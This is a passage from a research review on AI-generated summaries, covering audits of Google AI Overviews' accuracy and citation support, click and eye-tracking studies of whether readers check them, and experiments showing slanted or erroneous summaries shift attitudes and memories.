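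Agnoli and colleagues measured both support and accuracy on the same overviews. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they searched Google with 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from realistic health conversations, with physician-written criteria for marking each answer. After correcting for the strict checker, they estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation and could be checked, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one unsupported statement, Google told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake.

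An AI grader then marked the overviews against the physicians' criteria. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions. But for 2,065 overviews the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful statement that a good answer must avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained one. For example, one advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. These scores are probably somewhat harsh, because the criteria were meant for longer chatbot answers.

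Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between the two measures. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than the rest, and those without any citations scored about as well as those with them. This weakens the most obvious advice to readers, to check the links. Checking them shows whether the page agrees with the overview, but on these questions that was almost no indication of whether a physician would agree with it.

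For trending health queries, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims. Several differences could explain the gap. Their sample had only 74 health overviews, on topics in the news, whereas HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words and often describe complicated cases. The models used to check the claims also differed. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages cited for each statement, and Oumi only at the linked passages. The narrower tests are closer to what a reader would do, which is click the link beside a sentence and look for the fact there.

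### From an error rate to a number of errors

The New York Times estimated that Google's AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, in a passage excerpted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. An error rate of 9 percent would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot arrived at 57 million by rounding the error rate up to one in ten. Both totals assume that every search produces an overview, and most searches probably do not.

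| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews per hour | Wrong answers per hour at a 9% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million |
| 42% (Agarwal and Sen) | 240 million | 22 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 78 million | 7 million |

The 42% figure comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their everyday Google searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports an estimate of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. This estimate implies that overviews appear on half of all searches.

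Trending searches are an unusual sample. Half of those that Xu and colleagues collected were about sports. Two-word queries, the largest group, produced an overview only 3.4% of the time, and many were probably just the names of teams or players. Fewer than 8% of the trending searches were phrased as questions, the form most likely to produce an overview. But phrasing alone can't explain the difference. At the rates Xu and colleagues measured, 59% of everyday searches would have to be questions for the overall rate to reach 42%. Longer queries also produce overviews more often, even when they aren't questions, and Google says it holds back overviews on fast-changing topics, which are often the subject of trending searches. The long health questions from HealthBench produced an overview 96.4% of the time.

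The 42% is a better guide to ordinary use than the 9%, although it covers only American desktop users of one browser, and the five trillion searches come from phones and computers all over the world. The 9% comes from questions that OpenAI selected for difficulty and that each have one short answer, while people also search for opinions, instructions and products, where "wrong" is harder to define. If the error rate on everyday searches were 3%, the 22 million would fall to about 7 million. If overviews did as badly on everyday searches as on complicated health questions, the total would be higher.

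Multiplying the two rates also assumes that overviews are as accurate on the searches where Google chooses to show them as they were on Oumi's questions. If Google's system tends to withhold overviews that are likely to be wrong, the true number is lower. The result also includes wrong answers that people scroll past and ones where the reader, like Punwasi, notices the error.

### Output that outsiders cannot see

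All the audits of AI Overviews relied on automated searches, which Google tries to block. Oumi used a browser tool designed to hide the automation. Xu and colleagues tried again later whenever Google demanded proof that they were human, and they ask for official access that would make such measurements routine. They also ran each search in a fresh browser with no history, so they would have missed any way Google adapts overviews to a person's past searches. Overviews can also differ between identical searches made seconds apart.

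Agarwal and Sen's extension offers a way around that problem because it recorded results pages as participants saw them. They used it to study clicks and scrolling, not accuracy, but auditors could collect overviews the same way and check them if enough people agreed to share their searches.

Notification summaries are harder to audit. A volunteer who shared a month of them would also have to share the original messages, which were written by friends and colleagues who have not agreed to take part. Auditors can invent messages, as AI Forensics did, but then they must guess what real ones look like. Suggestions from agents such as Muse and Dots depend on one person's accounts and on everything the agent has stored about that person, so a second auditor could not easily reproduce a mistake the first had found.

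Software updates add to the difficulty because Apple can change the model with any of them, and Pandey and colleagues did not record which version of Apple's system they tested. Apple could solve most of these problems by running its summarizer, including the adapter, on a realistic set of notifications and publishing the error rate.

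## What people read, click and check in ordinary use

An audit can measure how often a summary is wrong, but not how often readers notice. Logs of everyday behavior come closest to measuring that. They record, for example, which links people open, how long a post stays on their screens and how soon they respond to an alert. The logs are large and realistic, but a reader can notice a mistake, or miss it, without doing anything that a log would record.

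### Skimming before AI summaries

The largest record comes from Facebook. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by a team led by S. Shyam Sundar, analyzed more than 35 million public posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* puts the number of such shares at about 80 billion over the four years.

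The team also looked at 2,969 links that Meta's fact-checking program had found to contain false content. According to Penn State, people shared these links more than 41 million times without clicking on them. They were more likely to share without clicking when a link's politics were closer to their own. If the same is true of AI summaries, readers are least likely to check errors that fit their views.

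The Facebook data cover only links that Americans shared more than 100 times, and only clicks on Facebook, so someone who had read the article on the newspaper's own site could count as not having opened it. Sharing a story also doesn't prove that a person believed it. Still, most people who shared a story did not open it, even though they had more reason to than people who were only scrolling past.

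People who open an article don't always read it either. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) used logs from about 12,000 regular users of Gunosy, a Japanese news app. In 28% of cases, readers returned to the list within five seconds of tapping a headline. Some of them may have been right to leave so soon, because five seconds can be enough to see that an article doesn't match its headline.

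In feeds, researchers usually measure how long a post is visible. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement in a social media browsing*, had 628 Americans scroll through an imitation feed of 120 posts. When two posts were fully on screen, the software counted both as viewed, because it could not tell where the person was looking. Participants spent slightly longer on sensational posts, about 4% more time for each standard deviation of sensationalism, but were more willing to like or share credible ones. People may therefore sometimes look longer at a post because they doubt it. Unlike "Netanyahu arrested", a wrong meeting time isn't surprising enough to prompt a longer look.

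In a pilot with 876 people, *Yourfeed* (2022) found that participants spent the most time on the top item in the feed and the least on the bottom one. It also criticizes experiments that show posts one at a time, because this forces people to attend to items they would normally scroll past.

Phone alerts compete for attention in a similar way. *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications* (Pielot, Vradi and Park, 2018) logged 794,525 notifications on 278 people's phones and found a median of 56 a day. *Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time* (2022) used logs from 18 people, who responded to 54% of their notifications within five minutes and 76% within an hour.

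People can read a notification well before they respond to it. *An in situ study of mobile phone notifications* (2014) points out that Android users can preview a message's sender and content in the list of alerts. If a user reads an alert at noon and swipes it away at one, the log will show only the swipe. *An experience sampling study* (2022) asked people why they dismissed notifications and found that they still valued many of those they dismissed, because the notification itself contained the information. A user who dismisses an AI summary may therefore have ignored it, or may have read it, believed it and had no further use for it.

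None of these studies measured how people read AI summaries. They make it plausible that many people who see a summary would not open the original, but almost all the evidence on AI text itself comes from Google Search.

### What Pew's panel did after a search

The Pew Research Center, an American research organization, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They belonged to a panel designed to represent the country and had agreed to install software that recorded every web address they visited. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the data further in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The panelists visited Google results pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

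On pages with an overview, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without.

Pew inferred all of this from the next address in each person's log. It counted a click on a source only if it led to one of the first three that the overview cited, so the 1% is probably a little low. Phones may also hide every source until the user taps "Show more". "Ending the session" meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, so it included both people who had found what they wanted and people who had switched apps to answer a text message.

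Google decides which searches get an overview, and those searches differ from the rest, so the comparison doesn't show that overviews cause people to click less. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that 60% of searches beginning with a question word produced an overview, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of their bank wants its website and will click through to it, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants a number and would probably click less often even if Google had never introduced overviews.

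Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that adjusted for the length of the query, whether it began as a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each panelist's general habits. On plain keyword searches, an overview was still associated with roughly half the odds of a click. But those three features of the wording are only a rough guide to what a person wants. The model's results suggest this limitation matters, because questions were more often the last search of a session even without an overview, and for questions the overview made much less difference to whether the session ended.

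Pew also had to reconstruct what people had seen by running the panelists' searches again in April, so some pages it counted as having an overview may not have had one in March. If these errors were random, the true gap between the two groups would be larger than the one Pew measured. Google rejected the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as quoted in PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks*.

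### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen avoided the main weakness of Pew's comparison by randomly assigning who would see overviews. Their browser extension recorded participants' searches and could change the results page before it appeared. Of the 1,065 participants, 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got Google's chat interface.

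The extension recorded when Google had tried to show an overview, even if the extension then hid it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore limit their comparison to searches for which Google had produced one. They revised their April draft in June, and the main figures changed slightly. The first two rows of the table give the June figures, as PPC Land reports them, and the other rows come from the April draft.

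| Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.37 (April: 0.38) | 0.62 (April: 0.61) |
| Searches with no click to an outside site, where Google produced an overview | 73% (April: 72%) | 54% (April: 54%) |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
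| Clicks per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

These clicks exclude advertisements. The revised estimate is that an overview reduced them by 39.8% and made searches with no such click 34.5% more likely. The last row is a check on the method, since the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved almost identically there.

The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. The first ordinary result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. However, Google did not place overviews at random, and it may put them lower down on searches where people were going to click anyway. The click rate on those searches was high with or without an overview, which suggests that it does.

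The effect also varied with the purpose of the search. Hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search when people were looking for information, which made up 71% of the sample. When they were trying to reach a particular site or buy something, the change was too small to distinguish from zero, although there were fewer of those searches. Because assignment was random, the results show that the overview itself reduces clicks on searches for information.

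The lost visits appear to have been ordinary ones, in which people read about as much as they usually do. The June revision found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people went back to the results page, how often they left a site within ten seconds, or how long they stayed. It measured these to test Google's argument that people who click after seeing an overview make better visits, which would imply that the lost clicks were of little value.

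After two weeks, participants who had seen overviews and those who had not gave practically the same ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of each group, including the one whose overviews had been removed, either had noticed no change to their search pages or were not sure. In an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal accepted that an overview might make each search slightly more convenient in a way that nobody remembers two weeks later. Sen added that the results were consistent when they later swapped the groups, removing overviews for the first and restoring them for the second.

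The study recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, but had fewer than the roughly 1,500 planned in its public registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The shortfall hardly matters for the main result, because the pilots suggested that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points. It matters more that all the participants used desktop computers, because an overview takes up much more of a phone's screen.

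The difference between 0.37 and 0.62 measures how much website reading an overview replaces, not how much checking people fail to do. People whose overviews were hidden had no AI answer to check, so their extra clicks were attempts to find an answer. Better sampling would not remove this limitation.

### When search became a chat

The third group comes closest to a comparison with AI output that users ask for. The extension sent these 295 people to Google's AI Mode whenever they searched Google. There, users can ask follow-up questions as in any chatbot. The group averaged 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual.

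The 0.53 is an average over all searches, with and without overviews. On searches with an overview, the ordinary group made an average of 0.37 clicks, almost the same as the AI Mode figure. This suggests that people open sources about as rarely after a chat answer as after an overview that appeared by itself, but the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different mixtures of searches. The AI Mode figure includes all searches, even those by people who only wanted to reach a particular site, while Google shows overviews mainly on searches for information. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which raises the AI Mode figure.

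Dropout further weakens the comparison. People left this group much faster than the other two. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed until the end rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the ordinary group, which averaged about 4 on a five-point scale. The true drop is likely larger, since the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left. Agarwal and Sen call the results from this group exploratory.

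Treating AI Mode as requested output is also a problem, because these participants had typed a query into a search engine and received a chat they had not chosen. A person who opens ChatGPT has decided that a chatbot is the right tool, and may trust the answer more for that reason, or know better how to question it. The AI Mode group does provide evidence about preferences. People put up with overviews and scarcely noticed when they disappeared, but many went to some trouble to escape an AI that had replaced their search results entirely.

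### Where people look and what they say about checking

Click logs don't record what people read on the results page itself (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *SearchLog*). Eye-tracking can capture some of that reading. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded the gaze of 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory. Each participant read ten short scenarios, such as wanting to know how much the average American gives to charity. For each scenario, they spent as long as they liked looking through a copy of a Google results page with an AI Overview at the top.

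On average, participants looked at the overview for 27 seconds and at the ten ordinary results together for 15, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. They spent 170 milliseconds on each word of the overview and about 100 on each word of the first result. Steady silent reading takes roughly 250 milliseconds a word, so they seem to have read a good part of the overview, though probably not all of it.

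How participants split their time between the overview and the links varied with the task. When they only had to find a fact, they spent 33 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the links. When they had to understand a subject, they spent 26 seconds on the overview and 18.5 on the links, a difference that could be due to chance. People may rely on an overview most for simple facts, where one wrong date or number makes the whole answer wrong.

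The laboratory setting encouraged participants to concentrate, since they had a task to finish and an eye-tracker in front of them. Of the 36 participants, 26 had a master's degree or a doctorate. The researchers also removed the source links from the overviews because the links were hard to combine with the equipment, so the study's click results can't show how often people check an overview by following its citations.

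Afterwards, 33 of the participants wrote about trust. Fifteen found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 found the overview more trustworthy, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference. Those who distrusted the overview gave many reasons, including that no person had written it and that it might have left out context. Four complained that it did not cite its sources, but the researchers, not Google, were responsible for that. Nearly everyone who trusted the overview mentioned convenience, although that is not a reason to believe a text.

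Eight people mentioned the need to check. One trusted the AI but wrote that they "double-check with the traditional search results". Comments from eight people in a laboratory are a poor basis for estimating what percentage of the public checks. But click logs cannot capture this kind of checking, because a person can compare an overview with the snippets below it without opening anything.

Other small studies found little or no change in clicks. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had 30 people use a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. Participants rarely expanded the summaries and clicked slightly fewer results when summaries were available. Researchers looking for papers need to read them, so a summary can replace less of their reading. Schott and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which Google's overviews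 drew people's gaze but did not change how often they clicked. A laboratory study of a few dozen people could easily miss an effect that Agarwal and Sen found across 68,089 searches.

Attitudes to AI seem to affect how much people read beyond an overview. Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how comfortable they were using AI tools to find information. The more comfortable participants opened outside pages about as often as everyone else when overviews were hidden, but about 0.14 fewer per search when overviews were shown. They may be better at judging when an overview is enough, or they may be less wary. Trust in AI-generated information followed a similar pattern, but that result could be due to chance.

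### What a missing click means

In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary for the Indian School of Business, Agarwal and Sen interpret the missing clicks as a sign that people were content with the answer on Google's page. Several findings fit this reading. People with overviews did not search more often than people without them, as they might have if the overviews had left their questions unanswered. They were also no less satisfied. Similarly, the phone owners who dismissed notifications they valued were content with what they could read without opening them.

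The more worrying interpretation is that people accept the answer without checking it. Nearly three quarters of the searches with an overview led to no outside page, and when people did click, they seldom chose the overview's sources. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put clicks on those sources at about 8% of all clicks. If they mean all clicks on search pages with an overview, that is about three source clicks per 100 overviews, compared with Pew's one, which is still very few.

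Neither number measures how often people catch errors. Stephen Punwasi caught the false overview about Hulk Hogan without clicking anything, while other people click for more detail, a recipe or a pair of shoes, with no thought of checking. Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health questions suggests that even a deliberate check of the links may fail.

Agarwal suggested a third explanation to Seufert: people use whatever is at the top. They stop at an overview if there is one, because it answers their question, and are equally happy to open a link if there isn't. On this account, readers who don't click never consider whether the overview is reliable or whether to check it. This fits the finding that few people noticed the overviews had gone, and it would make what goes at the top of the page more important than any advice to readers about checking.

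People can also be satisfied with a wrong answer. Someone who reads the overview with the wrong year for Bob Marley's museum may close the browser and later say in a survey that they were satisfied. The steady satisfaction scores in the experiment are therefore no evidence that the overviews were accurate. Not clicking may still be reasonable. If one answer in eleven is wrong, a person who opened a source every time would do ten unnecessary checks for each useful one, and that may not be worth the trouble for the date of a museum.

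Comparing clicks after accurate and inaccurate overviews would help distinguish these interpretations. If people opened other pages more often after inaccurate overviews, some of them must have sensed an error. Equal rates would mean that clicking does little to catch errors. The comparison would be harder to interpret for notification summaries, because people mostly open a message to answer it, whether or not they doubt the summary.

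## Experiments on what a summary leaves in the reader's mind

To find out what people believe after reading a summary, researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Click logs, by contrast, record what people do with a summary. Psychologists had used this experimental method on headlines and news previews for years before phones began to summarize alerts.

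### Headlines, repetition and previews

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested misleading headlines in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). Participants read accurate articles under headlines that either matched the main point or stressed a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year but had fallen over the decade, and its misleading headline mentioned only the rise. Readers remembered details that matched the headline better than other details. Another article quoted an expert who considered genetically modified food safe. Readers who saw it under a headline about health risks predicted higher future health costs. These participants had the whole article, so opening the source after reading a bad summary may not completely undo the first impression.

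Repetition also makes claims more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand showed people real and fabricated headlines as they had appeared on Facebook, then asked them to judge the accuracy of those headlines mixed with new ones. Participants rated the fabricated headlines they had already seen as more accurate than the new fabricated ones, and the difference persisted a week later. Most people still disbelieved most of the fabricated headlines, and repetition did not make absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, more believable. If summaries work the same way, seeing "Netanyahu arrested" twice on the lock screen would make it slightly more believable, but seeing "ate chickens instead" twice would not.

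Previews can leave people overconfident. In *A Little Bit of Knowledge* (2019), Nicolas Anspach, Jay Jennings and Kevin Arceneaux gave one group a full newspaper article about genetically modified food and another a mock Facebook feed with a short preview of the article. A third group read nothing. Everyone then answered factual questions and estimated how well they had done. People who saw the preview knew a little more than those who had read nothing, but they overestimated their knowledge, and people who feel informed have less reason to open the article.

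People wrote the texts in all three experiments. The results make similar effects from AI summaries likely but do not show how large those effects would be.

### Slanted summaries on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on AI summaries in search, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They are a different team from the one that audited AI Overviews on trending searches. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 American adults to look through a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

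Four fifths of the participants also saw an "AI Overview" of about 100 words, either above the search results or among them. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it from the same results, with instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added a slant and some emphasis, but no information that wasn't elsewhere on the page.

Participants then rated the food or practice on six-point scales, such as one from "harmful" to "beneficial", and said how likely they were to consume or use it. Higher numbers in the table are more favorable.

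| What the page contained | Average attitude | Average intention |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of benefits, at the top | 3.89 | 3.65 |
| Summary of benefits, in the middle | 3.74 | 3.53 |
| No summary | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Summary of harms, in the middle | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Summary of harms, at the top | 2.92 | 3.01 |

With the two positions combined, summaries moved attitudes toward their own slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms), an average shift of about 0.38 points. That is a modest effect on any one person, but it came from a single short text shown alongside eight opposing or neutral results.

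The evidence on intentions and policy is weaker. Xu, Dash and colleagues report that summaries influenced both, but this result comes from a test that considers the benefit and harm summaries together, which they adopted after registering their original plan. When the two kinds of summary were tested separately, only the harm summaries reliably changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the experiment does not prove that harm summaries persuade more than benefit summaries.

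The summary shifted attitudes even in the middle of the page. Moving it to the top strengthened that effect but made no reliable difference to intentions or policy support. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, by contrast, overviews lower on the page barely changed how often people clicked. An overview could therefore change opinions without visibly affecting click logs.

About 19% of participants wrongly reported whether their page had contained an AI summary. The label was small, and one person later told the researchers in writing that they had answered "no" by mistake because they had been concentrating on other parts of the page. Among those who did have a summary, about three quarters said they had noticed and read it. The results were the same after the researchers excluded everyone who had answered wrongly, so the effect did not depend on those people. This check does not show whether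 a summary influenced the people who failed to recognize it as AI.

People who trusted AI more moved further toward the summary on several measures, and summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic. Participants rated their trust in AI and familiarity with the topic after seeing the page, so the page may have affected both ratings. If the pattern is real, it is a concern for news alerts, which are usually about something the reader has not heard about yet.

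A slanted summary can also change how much people will pay. In a separate study, participants chose between pairs of household products such as kettles and water filters. For one product in each pair, the review had become more positive when an AI summarized it, while the other product's review kept its original tone. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports that people preferred the products with the more positive summaries and would pay 4.5% more for them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* presents the result as a contrast between AI summaries and reviews by people. But by ScienceBlog's account the texts also differed in tone, so the experiment does not show that AI authorship made people more willing to buy. The result shows that a summarizer can make a product more attractive without inventing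 features, and an audit that looks only for false statements could miss this.

### Before or after the reviews

A shopping site shows a summary of reviews on the same page as the reviews themselves, so a shopper may read either first. Wang and colleagues tested whether the order matters. They asked 278 participants to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend rather than for themselves, so that their own budgets and needs would affect their answers less.

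Participants rated each product three times, scoring how they felt about it and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales. They gave the first ratings after seeing the product's picture and description from Amazon, the second after reading either the AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and the third after reading the other. The change from one stage to the next measured the influence of the text they had just read. For example, if a participant rated a camera 3 after the description, 4 after the summary and 2 after the reviews, the summary raised the rating by one point and the reviews lowered it by two.

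The summaries and reviews were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they agreed for some products and conflicted for others. The researchers made the camera's negative summary by reversing the judgments in Amazon's real one while keeping its sentence structure. Fast autofocus became slow autofocus, and thrilled customers became disappointed ones.

Participants' ratings generally moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. Reading order had the greatest effect. A summary was more influential when participants read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews were about equally influential in either position.

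That last result helps to explain the first. The reviews kept their influence when they came second, so the summary probably had less effect in that position not just because people had already made up their minds. People seem to have treated the summary as a reasonable starting point that better evidence could replace, and to have given it less weight once they had formed an opinion from reviews.

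When the AI summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had predicted. This is the most encouraging result in these experiments, because it suggests that people can recover from a misleading summary if they then read what it summarizes. But the survey showed every participant the reviews, and Facebook users shared most links without opening them. On a phone, the summary comes first and is often the only thing people read.

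The finding that participants underestimated the summary's influence is based on how they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, after each product and again at the end. The reviews ranked above the summary even when the summary had changed ratings more. The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance".

The rankings are imperfect evidence of whether people recognize a summary's influence, because they measure how helpful people found each text. Someone could correctly remember that the summary changed their mind about the camera and still find the reviews more helpful because they contained more detail. A better test would ask people how much each text had changed their opinion and compare their answers with the change in their ratings. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say they do not rely on AI summaries.

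### When the summary contradicts what the reader saw

The two experiments above measured opinions, which have no correct answer. Experiments on memory can measure errors directly, because the researchers know what the participant saw. Most of these experiments derive from work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus on the "misinformation effect". *The history of an idea*, by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, defines it as the tendency to report misleading information received after an event as if it were one's own memory.

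SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes two of the early studies. In 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher estimates when the question used "smashed" instead of "hit". A week later, those whose question had used "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, although the film had shown none. In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed 1,242 people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Some then received information that described a stop sign as a yield sign, or the reverse, and they did worse on a later memory test.

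*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) applied the 1978 idea to AI summaries. The experiment used two 25-second animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The clips were almost identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

They first tested how well AI models could describe the clips. They had ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarize each clip five times, in at least 300 words and without speculation, which produced 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles, every summary had between 7 and 21 mistakes, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit anyone. On average, the summaries omitted about half of the event's central details. Sixty percent added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles.

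These figures can't be used to estimate how often notification summaries are wrong. Twenty outputs from one prompt are a small sample, and one of the two models is a lightweight version from 2025. The models also described a video, whereas the software on phones shortens text. But the missing collision shows that a summary can be long, fluent and mostly plausible while leaving out the one event that matters.

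In the second part of the study, people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary that named either the correct sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions. The results cover the 328 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. SmarterArticles reports that 83.6% of those who read the accurate summary identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. Participants still remembered some of the clip, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it took place by day or night.

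The difference of 38.8 percentage points is very large, but it combines the harm done by the wrong summary with the help given by the accurate one, which named the correct sign for people who had forgotten it. A third group whose summary did not mention the sign would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

The scores also don't prove that the summary replaced anyone's memory. Suppose that 50 of 100 people remember the sign and 50 have forgotten it. Without a summary, those who forgot would guess, and about 75 people would answer correctly. If they instead believe the summary, all 100 people answer correctly after an accurate one and 50 after a misleading one. This gap is larger than the real one, even though nobody's memory has changed. The real score after a misleading summary, 44.8%, is below 50%, but with roughly 160 people in the group, the difference could be due to chance.

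It matters to a court whether a summary changed a witness's memory or filled a gap in it. The distinction matters less for news alerts, because the reader usually did not see the event and has no memory of it to replace.

The researchers planted the error about the sign by editing AI-written summaries. This gave them control, but it meant they tested a wrong detail rather than the omissions that were so common in the first part of their study. Someone who had watched a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice if a summary left that out, but someone who had seen nothing could not.

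According to Sun Media's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, participants were misled just as much when they knew that an AI had written the summary. Their familiarity with AI and their trust in it made no difference either. In the search experiment, by contrast, trust in AI was associated with larger shifts. One possible reason is that people who distrust AI are wary of its opinions about raw milk but would not think to question its account of a road sign.

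### A similar result and a weaker one

Another study found the same kind of effect with text alone. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report distorted both their memory and their perception of the incident, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). The effect therefore does not depend on comparing a text with a video.

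An earlier experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the honest one or no summary, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories.

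With 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of about two thirds of a standard deviation. The shift in the search experiment was less than half that size. The result is therefore compatible with a moderate effect from summaries, but it is evidence against assuming that every false summary will mislead people as strongly as the wrong road sign did. That sign was a single detail with one obvious alternative, and the memory test was about exactly that detail.

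### How far the results apply to a phone alert

None of these experiments used notifications, and all asked people to read. Participants in the search experiment spent an average of 95 to 103 seconds on pages that contained a summary, while many alerts get only a glance. Inattention could make errors less harmful, because a person who hardly takes in an alert may forget it at once, or more harmful, because one who takes in only "minister resigns" is less likely to wonder whether it is true. The experiments cannot show which happens more often, because they kept everyone's attention high.

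The texts were also much longer than an alert. The search summaries had about 100 words, Amazon's summary is a full paragraph, and the prompt for the crash summaries set a minimum of 300 words. A longer text has more room for persuasion, but also more details that might make a reader suspicious. A three-word alert may contain only one claim, and if that claim is wrong, the reader has nothing true to remember from it.

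Timing is another difference. The search and shopping experiments asked for opinions within minutes. Participants in the crash experiment waited a day or two between the clip and the summary, but they took the memory test in the same session as they read the summary. In the 1978 study, misleading information had a larger effect when it came just before the test than when it came straight after the event. The 44.8% may therefore have been measured when the error's effect was near its strongest. Someone who reads a false alert on Monday might not repeat it until Friday, and by then they may have forgotten it or heard the correct version.

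Other differences suggest that alerts could have more influence than the laboratory texts. The mock search page surrounded each slanted summary with other views, and the shopping survey made everyone read the reviews. A lock screen neither shows other views nor requires any further reading. The alert may also show the name of a newspaper the phone's owner trusts, while the search experiment used invented web addresses so that no source would seem more credible than another.

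An experiment on real notifications would therefore need to run on people's own phones and not tell them what to read. For each news alert, a research app could randomly show either the publisher's text or an AI summary. Participants would agree to this in advance but would not know which alerts the study was about. News alerts are the best place to start because, unlike private messages, their original text is public.

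Hours later, and again after a week, the app would ask a few factual questions, for example whether the finance minister is still in office. Some questions would have to be about stories the participant never received, to show how many people would answer wrongly anyway. The questions would also need neutral wording, since Loftus and Palmer showed that a single verb can change what people report. Asking participants how sure they are would show whether a summary makes them overconfident, as the Facebook preview did.

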